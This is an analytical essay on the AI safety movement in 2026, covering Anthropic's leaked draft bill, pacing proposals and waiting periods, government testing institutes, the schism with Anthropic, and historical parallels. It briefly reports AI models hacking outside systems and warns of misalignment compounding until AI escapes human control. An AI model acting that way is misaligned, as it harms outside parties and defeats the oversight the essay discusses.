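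Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, in areas such as public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It left laws on child safety and civil rights alone. It would have largely replaced the law at the top of Amodei's list of good but costly actions.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, would override state laws in much the same way. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects to what the states would have got in exchange. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators,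 and would have to consider how blocking a model might hurt its developer. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of releasing the model. The draft also appeared to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model as a catastrophic risk. Hashim acknowledges that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

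Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said that some congressional offices had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He also promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model.

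The concern about abuse deserves more weight than some critics gave it. The Trump administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of Claude. Anthropic has good reason to fear a law that lets the same officials block its products at will. Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously but answers that ordinary safety law is a poor model for irreversible mistakes, and that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterward.

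Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The draft would have weakened outside control of the labs, and outsiders stopped it, at least in that form. That is a good sign for the movement's independence, though the critics learned what was in the draft only because someone leaked it.

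### When company heads ask to slow down

The best argument for the companies is that their leaders have begun to repeat the movement's demand. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in the fall of 2026, called for outside evaluators inside the labs, joint control by governments and industry over the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators and has since begun working with some.

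Part 2 followed on November 30 and outlined legislation. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed auditors would test it. Evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also proposed a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. This outline is much closer to what the October critics wanted than the leaked draft was. Anthropic had said that some of these ideas were too new for the draft, so the criticism may not have caused the change, but the timing suggests that it helped.

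In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic delayed it to improve security and alignment, not in response to an incident. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research.

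Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the length of the delay. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the later run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

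Waiting periods do more because they apply repeatedly as AI helps build better AI. The group compared their effects on two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
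| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions, and they come from people who want AI research to pause as soon as possible. They also measure only delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the table won't include that benefit. Even so, the estimate separates the harm to a company from the time gained for the world. A delay can hurt a company badly, because its competitors keep moving, while gaining the world almost no time.

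Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland's group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, they think it would require an international agreement. Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which companies cannot resolve by making concessions.

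Anthropic's delay is best described as preemption. The company granted a small part of what campaigners wanted, at real cost, but set the terms without bargaining with them. If Congress required the waiting period and the evaluators, these measures would become a real gain.

OpenAI made its proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, or how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 roughly means that the prediction is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants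 Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures its models on private computer code. The logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

A shared limit requires scores that can be compared across labs. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that they can't be, because each lab tests on its own code. He added that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, and that this "may be a more dangerous path." His example was two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss near 0.904, so perplexity would not show a difference between them, but Anthropic's own index of capability gives GPT-4o 127 and o1 142.5.

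Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost." If so, the pause went further than Anthropic's later delay in one respect, because it also stopped evaluation. Their essay names no outside verifier, and nobody outside the company has confirmed what stopped or for how long. Until somebody does, both the pause and OpenAI's proposed limits remain open questions. That same September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which is a good reason not to rely on the company's word.

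### The British and American institutes

Governments have absorbed the movement's ideas mainly by creating institutes to test AI models. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes that AI makes easier, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

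The institute's new name alarmed people who saw it as a surrender to the Trump administration, but the change harmed the AI safety movement less than it harmed AI ethics researchers. The institute kept testing frontier models, often before release, and studying how AI might escape human control. A few months later it launched a fund of about £15 million for outside alignment research. Britain spent public money on work the movement had asked for, hired people from the movement to do it and published many of the results. This work has produced real knowledge but gives the government little power, because the institute depends on the labs' cooperation for early access and can't stop a release.

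The US AI Safety Institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up inside the Commerce Department, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its announced tasks still include voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems, promote American leadership in international standards and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

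The center began with safety as its purpose and now also serves the industry it tests, much as the mediation centers came to serve the courts. Calling this co-optation would be premature, because the testing survived and another administration might have closed the center. One of its first prominent reports under the new name found that the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. That may well be true, but the finding did not harm any American company. A finding that made an American lab delay or change a product would be better evidence of the center's independence.

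### The White House accord

Calvin's complaint about safety "from second place" referred to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump presented on September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to Basu, the one-page text calls for four layers of checks and audits, some by outside evaluators and some by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding." Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

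The accord took up one of Amodei's proposals by encouraging other labs to accept the kind of evaluators that Anthropic had already promised. It also vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations." Amodei and David Sacks each described the accord in a way that served his own interests. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start," while Sacks said on X that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

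So far the accord is co-optation. It uses the movement's language about superintelligence and auditing, but the companies that signed made no commitments that a court or regulator could enforce. Basu reports that it made self-regulation Washington's official response to an alarming run of safety failures. This could discourage Congress from going further, because legislators who oppose a safety law can now say that the companies have already agreed to act safely. This assessment would change if evaluators gained access to all six companies with the right to publish their findings, or if Congress used the accord as the first draft of a law.

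## How the movement is splitting

People in the AI safety movement have long disagreed about whether Anthropic does more good than harm. In November 2026, some who had seen the company as a flawed ally began to campaign against it.

### Disagreement, division of labor and schism

Members of a movement can disagree and still work together. They can also divide the labor. One group might negotiate with officials while another pickets outside, and each may benefit from the other's work even if the two rarely speak. Factionalism begins when members organize against one another, for example to control a group's money or choose its leaders. A schism occurs when a faction leaves or openly turns against the rest.

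Activists with different jobs often criticize each other in public, so a division of labor can look like a feud. A lobbyist, for example, may find protesters embarrassing and still want them to win. One sign of a feud is that at least one group would be glad to see the other fail.

In Gamson's data on 53 American challenging groups, fewer than a quarter of the 23 that had a factional split won new advantages, compared with about 70% of the other 30. This link between splits and failure survived the later reanalyses, but it doesn't prove that splits cause failure, since losing can also make members quarrel. Because Gamson studied quarrels inside single organizations, his finding applies more directly to a fight within PauseAI than to one between Anthropic and a separate nonprofit.

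Most explanations of schism focused on an organization's own beliefs and structure. In 1997 the sociologist Deborah Balser compared several movement organizations and argued that outside conditions matter too. She pointed to changes in political opportunity, repression, contact with other movement organizations, and the supply of money and other resources. Such changes can force members into a choice they had been able to postpone. If a government offers talks, for example, they have to decide whether to attend. Balser chose organizations already known for their divisions, so her study can't show how often groups stay united under the same conditions.

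Most of these conditions changed for AI safety in 2026, and Balser argues that favorable changes can split a movement as easily as unfavorable ones. Public alarm in September and a new Congress in November created political opportunities, anger about data centers brought safety campaigners into contact with other causes, and Anthropic's stock market debut was expected to bring the movement more money than it had ever had. Repression changed least, because the government's attacks were mostly verbal.

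### Where the lines run

NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes the debate over AI as having many perspectives rather than two sides. The same is true within and around the movement, where allies in one dispute are often opponents in the next.

AI ethics researchers object that focusing on future catastrophes draws attention away from people AI already harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic's safety policies have had this fault from the start, neglecting even ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. Cybersecurity researchers say criminals have already used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data. Safety researchers answer that a catastrophe could kill far more people and that the damage would be irreversible. The two camps compete for money and attention, but both can support outside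 audits of the labs.

The argument over working inside the labs is more bitter, because each side thinks the other may be making a catastrophe more likely. According to Jacob Coxon's account in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's staff believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so humanity has the best chance if they build superpowerful AI first. Opponents reply that every lab can reason this way. To make this point, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong (quoted in Transformer).

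Mowshowitz traces much of this dispute to the question of how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. If it mainly takes sincere concern and excellent operations, Anthropic is a good company to have in the lead, but if it takes much more than that, Anthropic could be the best of the labs and still not be good enough. People who work at a lab don't necessarily want it to go faster. Of the 1,134 lab employees who had signed the public statement Pacing the Frontier by late July 2026, 533 worked at Anthropic.

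Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, divides people who agree about most other things. Supporters of a ban argue that people will be unable to check the work and that small faults could grow from one generation to the next. PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns* quotes Anthropic as warning of the same danger, that the rare misalignment in today's systems could compound "until we lose control of them." PauseAI concludes that development should stop. Dario Amodei, who rejects a general pause, would slow the process with outside evaluators and waiting periods.

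Much of this dispute is about enforcement. If some labs or countries secretly broke a ban, the least scrupulous developer would take the lead, as supporters of managed development fear. But a waiting period has the same weakness, since a lab could secretly use a new model for research before the period ended. Anyone who thinks inspectors could enforce a waiting period has less reason to call a ban unenforceable.

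The newest quarrel is about whether some effective altruists would accept AI as humanity's successor. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has become too open to handing the future to AI and that "humanists" should take the lead. In a related essay for the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

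The people they criticize would describe their views differently. Many utilitarians think that suffering and happiness matter equally in any being that can feel them, so an AI that could feel them would deserve moral concern. Some think that a distant future with many happy AIs could be good. Neither belief implies that anyone should risk human extinction to reach that future, and effective altruists have spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to prevent extinction. Hendrycks's charge needs evidence that people with power at the labs would accept that risk. Researchers could survey them anonymously, though those who would accept the risk might not admit it.

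### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic began as a split from OpenAI. Its seven founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which the company counted among its closest allies for most of the next five years.

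Relations worsened during 2026, with the end of the promise to pause, Coxon's resignation and the leaked draft bill. After Coxon left, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which, seven months earlier, it had removed the promise to pause.

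On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

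According to its introduction, the statement singles out Anthropic, even though its rivals are racing too, because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to advance its business and political ambitions. In its announcement, the center also accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

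Some of these charges are better founded than others. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but it did so openly, publishing the new policy and its reasons. Its draft bill would have overridden stronger state laws, but the company had also supported California's SB 53. The charge of racing is the hardest for Anthropic to answer, because Amodei's strategy requires the company to stay near the front.

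The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center joined a coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) acknowledge in the center's newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that the center led the statement. About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026), and more than 1,000 had signed by November 24.

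About 20 of the 92 people named on the statement's website work for organizations devoted to AI safety. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, and the leaders of PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the ideas behind AI safety, also signed, as did Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics. Most of the rest are academics and public figures with no job in the movement, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the mathematician Peter Scholze.

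The most surprising signatory is Guillaume Verdon, who founded "effective accelerationism," a movement to build AI as fast as possible, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. An early statement of its principles said the movement had no special loyalty to biological life, an attitude that Hendrycks condemns in utilitarians. Hendrycks said that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. They could all sign the coalition's statement because it proposes no law. Verdon and the leaders of PauseAI would presumably take opposite sides on a bill to ban recursive self-improvement.

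The absences from the list of signatories show how far the break extends. The signatories include a co-founder of xAI and a former OpenAI researcher, but none lists a current job at METR, Coefficient Giving or a frontier lab, and neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio signed. Some groups may not have signed because they feared losing grants, as Hendrycks alleges, but others work with Anthropic or think singling it out is unfair.

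On November 19, more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, but KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some were worried about an AI bubble. The speakers included Coxon and David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who had signed the statement. By 2:30 p.m. the crowd had thinned, and police had handcuffed at least four people for blocking the front doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) identifies one of them as Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI.

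Steven Adler worked on safety research at OpenAI and later helped start Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for the industry. He told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed." This is secondhand evidence, and those researchers may not think Anthropic is the most careless lab. A company that took more care than its rivals could still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe if it built the most powerful systems first.

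An Anthropic spokesperson answered with Amodei's usual defense, that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, and added, "We remain true to our vision." Daniela Amodei had made a similar case at the stock exchange, saying Anthropic's "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies. Neither statement addresses the main complaint, that even a careful company speeds up the race by taking part in it.

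The November break was a schism because prominent members of the movement openly turned against Anthropic, a company the movement had largely staffed. The break has not yet split the movement as a whole, since many organizations still deal with both Anthropic and its critics.

### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Some people in AI safety think the movement needs millions of supporters, while others think that trying to recruit them would ruin it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht argued against recruiting them because good AI policy changes as quickly as the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by the time he wrote. A few experts can drop such a demand in a week, but ordinary supporters may see the change as a betrayal. Supporters would also have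 trouble knowing whether they were winning, because nobody can directly observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits.

Leicht expected more popular causes to take over such a movement. People would join because they disliked technology companies or feared for their jobs, and its leaders would find it easier to campaign on those issues than on loss of control. This might produce plenty of AI regulation that did little to prevent a catastrophe.

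Leicht also feared that organizing would discredit support that already existed. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thought they did so because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If safety donors had paid to organize that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it fake. He preferred narrow groups that represent a real constituency, such as Encode, which began in youth advocacy and has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

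Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, called this attitude a kind of "anti-politics." He told Transformer that Congress would pass AI laws regardless, and that the constituencies that had organized would shape them. On this view, expert arguments can't match the industry's money, but customers, workers and voters have power over companies if they are organized. Extinction also came last among worries about AI in every demographic group in the Seismic Foundation's survey, so people who want a bill to address it may need allies.

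John Sherman, now president of the AI Risk Network, still cares most about extinction but wants to reach people through "side roads" such as children's safety and data centers. Advocates of protest also point to California's SB 1047 as a case where moderation did not win the industry's consent. The 2024 bill's requirements were fairly light, but several AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it.

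Both sides rely on claims that researchers could test. To find out whether politicians discount organized support, as Leicht believes, researchers could send legislative offices the same constituent letters and tell only some of the offices that a funded campaign had arranged them. To find out whether other causes push concern about extinction aside, they could compare a coalition's demands from year to year and see which ones reached legislation. To test Sherman's claim, they could follow recruits who joined because of a data center and see whether they cared more about extinction a year later. None of these tests could show whether a mass movement would make extinction less likely.

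Events since Leicht wrote have supported parts of both arguments. As he predicted, opponents accused the movement of manufacturing public alarm, but senators from both parties still took Coxon's warning seriously. Campaigners have also been more flexible than he expected. Many who had called for a pause on training larger models now demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. But these are mostly committed activists, who follow the technology far more closely than ordinary supporters would.

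The movement's protests also remain very small. One in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The November protest drew a number in the same range, even though tens of millions of people had seen Coxon's post in between. The November protest was on a Thursday, when many people were at work, but a cause with mass support should still draw more people than that. Nobody has built a mass movement yet, so Leicht's fears about what one would do are still largely untested.

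### When radicals help moderates

A movement's most extreme members can change how the public sees everyone else in it. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates.

In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines published a study of major civil rights organizations' outside income from 1957 to 1970. The moderate groups' income rose sharply during the 1960s, as riots spread and younger activists turned to Black Power. More militant organizations, such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, lost much of their support. Haines concluded that fear of the militants had made white donors, foundations and officials more willing to pay for moderates. His explanation fits the timing, but Congress was also passing civil rights laws and funding new social programs in those years. Haines had no comparable movement without militants, so he couldn't tell how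 much of the increase they had caused.

In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, then read about a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group's tactics and aims were moderate or radical. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

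The effect was modest. The experiments had about 1,400 people each, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, so a result could be statistically significant even if few people changed their minds. Markus Ostarek and colleagues also found a small change outside the laboratory when they surveyed the same group of British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organization, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, though other news that week could have contributed.

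These results give little support to the common argument that activists should demand a ban because it makes smaller demands look reasonable. In the experiments, it was the other group's tactics that made the moderates more attractive. If the result carries over to AI, blocking Anthropic's doors might help groups that lobby for audits more than demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement would. It might also help Anthropic, because its lobbyists could look moderate to a senator who had just seen the protesters on television.

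The effect is likely to turn negative when the public can't tell the groups apart. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see them as clearly separate. Participants in the experiments could easily tell them apart because they read descriptions of two distinct groups. AI safety groups are much easier to confuse, so protesters' mistakes are a greater risk to an audit group that shares their funder than the experiments suggest.

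Violence by radicals can also hurt a movement's moderates. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise change their votes. The violence probably shifted white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%. Moderate groups may have raised more money in those years, as Haines found, even as the politicians they needed lost votes. The attack on Altman's home caused no visible backlash of this kind, perhaps because nobody was hurt.

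### What the break could cost

Research on radical flanks suggests that separate organizations with different tactics can help one another, while Gamson's data suggest that organizations with internal factions are more likely to fail. These findings make an open break less worrying than a long fight inside a shared institution. Employees who think Anthropic is reckless may do more good by joining its critics than by spending years losing internal disputes.

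The break also gives the critics a better answer to the charge that safety groups exist to protect Anthropic from competition, because the charge is harder to believe of organizations that called Anthropic unsafe the day before its debut.

But the critics still need people inside Anthropic. Coxon's warning was powerful because he had worked there, and a safety researcher who wants to raise an alarm may hesitate to go to people who call the whole company reckless. Employees may also start to dismiss outside criticism as hostility. Davenport's work suggests that this kind of distrust does the most damage in a crisis, when people have to decide quickly whom to believe.

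Amodei's proposed waiting period could be the next test of whether the movement splits. It is far weaker than a ban on recursive self-improvement, but campaigners could accept it as a first step. If they and Anthropic lobby Congress for the same bill, the movement will not have split, even if they insult each other in public. It will have split if the campaigners try to defeat the bill, on the grounds that it would make the race look respectable, while other safety groups work to pass it.

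## Which earlier movements kept their influence

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. Muehlhauser chose historical cases partly for their resemblance to research on the risks of advanced AI, which the foundation wanted to build up. The study concludes that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to grow a field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centers, and that these often work.

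Six earlier movements, several of them among Muehlhauser's cases, each resemble AI safety in some way. A reasonable test of lasting influence is whether, about two decades after a movement's peak, its own people could still change what governments or courts did. By that test, the atomic scientists and American environmentalists kept their influence, and so has the conservative legal movement, though it may not have passed its peak yet. The nuclear freeze campaign, the population control movement and the advocates of molecular nanotechnology lost theirs.

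### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign had the mass following that AI safety's campaigners still lack. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop alone, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a mutual halt. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, nearly a million people joined a rally in New York on June 12, 1982. That fall, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held referendums. President Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence of Soviet control. Support in the polls stayed at about 72% the following year.

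Congress took up the proposal for a nuclear freeze and weakened it. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) describes how the House resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 as members added qualifications. The nonbinding version that passed in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, asked the president only to decide "when and how" to seek a freeze. A week later Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads (Maar, *A Force to be Reckoned With*). The Senate rejected the freeze that November. Reagan won re-election in 1984, the press lost interest, and in 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group.

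Wittner attributes the decline to these defeats and to the rapid fall in media coverage after 1983. Maar puts more blame on the campaign's popularity, because politicians could win votes by endorsing a freeze and then vote for the missiles. In March 1983, Reagan also offered frightened voters an alternative by announcing a plan for a shield against incoming missiles. One White House aide argued in a memo that the administration would not co-opt any significant part of the movement without adopting "freeze language." The anonymous writer of another memo suggested using the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, many of whom supported a freeze. Peterson (2011) argues in *Peace through strength* that the White House used such issues to separate conservative Christians from the secular activists who ran the campaign.

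Historians disagree about whether the freeze campaign failed. J. Michael Hogan argued that it had little influence, and several recent accounts of Reagan credit his own hatred of nuclear weapons for the treaties of the late 1980s. Wittner and Cortright credit the movement. Their best evidence is that Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," shortly after the freeze reached Congress and almost three years before Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. But the treaties came only after Gorbachev took power, so public pressure was not enough to produce them.

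Cortright took part in the campaign, which gives him a reason to see its influence in what followed. He has also seen activists underestimate their influence. In 1987 he attended a conference of German Greens who were glum about a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles in Europe. They had marched for that, but they thought they had failed because they hadn't stopped the missiles from arriving.

The movement had more success against a single weapon, the MX missile. The original plan was to build 200 of them and move them across 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities and the Mormon Church joined peace groups in opposing it, and the government gave up the basing scheme. After several more years of lobbying, Congress settled on 50 missiles in 1985. Local opponents of data centers could be similar allies for AI safety. They can stop a data center from being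 built near them, but they have much less power over what a company trains at another site.

### Population control

Like AI safety, the population control movement relied on a few donors and made alarming forecasts. John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council in 1952. Its major funders were Rockefeller himself, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Ford Foundation, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Women's Rights in the Population Field*. Ford gave the council $94 million in its first 23 years, Philanthropy Roundtable reports. The council paid to train demographers around the world, and by the mid-1960s the American government was funding family planning abroad. *Stall in fertility decline in Eastern African countries* (Ezeh, Mberu and Emina, 2009) traces the results: the number of developing countries whose governments had official policies supporting family planning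 rose from two in 1960 to 74 by 1975, and international funding reached about $512 million a year in 1985.

Some of the forecasts were wrong. Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because harvests grew faster than he expected.

Coercion did more damage to the population control movement. *Reconceiving International History* (Manela 2009) reviews Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception*, a critical history of the movement. In 1971 an official in the Indian state of Gujarat boasted of sterilizing 223,060 people in sixty days, and the International Planned Parenthood Federation advised halting support for the program. At a 1974 United Nations conference in Bucharest, the Western experts who led the movement hoped for agreement on the dangers of population growth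 but met fierce opposition from feminists and many governments of poorer countries. The worst abuses in India came during the state of emergency from 1975 to 1977. *Sterilization regret in India* reports around 8 million sterilizations in that period, most of them forced. Voters removed the government in 1977.

In 1994 another United Nations conference, in Cairo, adopted a program centered on reproductive health and women's rights. *Thirty years of 'strange bedmates'* (Senderowicz and Nandagiri, 2025) describes the bargain behind it, in which population controllers renounced coercion and feminists accepted that governments could still promote voluntary contraception to lower birth rates. Senderowicz and Nandagiri argue that the aims of population control survived within the new field of reproductive health, expressed in feminist language. If so, each side partly absorbed the other, but the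 population control movement no longer set the terms.

Family planning lost less funding than the fall in its share of international assistance suggests. Donor support fell from $560 million to $460 million between 1995 and 2003, or by 18%. Ezeh and colleagues cite estimates that family planning's share fell from about 54% in 1995 to less than 5% in 2007, mostly because funding for HIV grew rapidly.

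The new field also inherited the old one's dependence on a dominant funder. The American aid agency USAID supplied 57% of aid for the Cairo program in 2012, according to *Sexual and reproductive health services in universal health coverage*. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, and *Reproductive health at crossroads* predicts that the withdrawal of major donors will disrupt services.

Connelly sees the movement as imperialism by other means. Manela replies that national leaders made the final decisions. India included family planning in its first five-year plan, just as the international network was forming, and China launched the most coercive program with few international connections. A more favorable review in The New York Review of Books credits a largely American effort with making family planning available even in remote parts of many developing countries. These judgments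 are compatible, because donors helped millions of people get contraceptives they wanted but also provided money and respectability to governments they could not control. AI safety campaigners could face the same problem if a government cited extinction risk to justify spying on ordinary computer users.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Other scientists took the name of Eric Drexler's movement, nanotechnology, for their own work. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler, an engineer, described "assemblers," tiny machines that would place atoms precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves could escape human control. Like the early AI safety movement, his supporters were a small group of enthusiasts who relied largely on philanthropy. The two groups overlapped, and Drexler later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

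The word "nanotechnology" came into wide use. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in 2003 George W. Bush signed a law authorizing about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Muehlhauser mistakenly dates the initiative to 2003, the year of the law. The initiative largely excluded Drexler and favored more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is what most people now mean by nanotechnology.

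Muehlhauser found a similar history in cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. In both fields, advocates sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of established scientists in closely related fields. Those scientists resented the attention and tried to keep the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, researchers who study the freezing of living tissue changed their society's bylaws to bar cryonicists from joining. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

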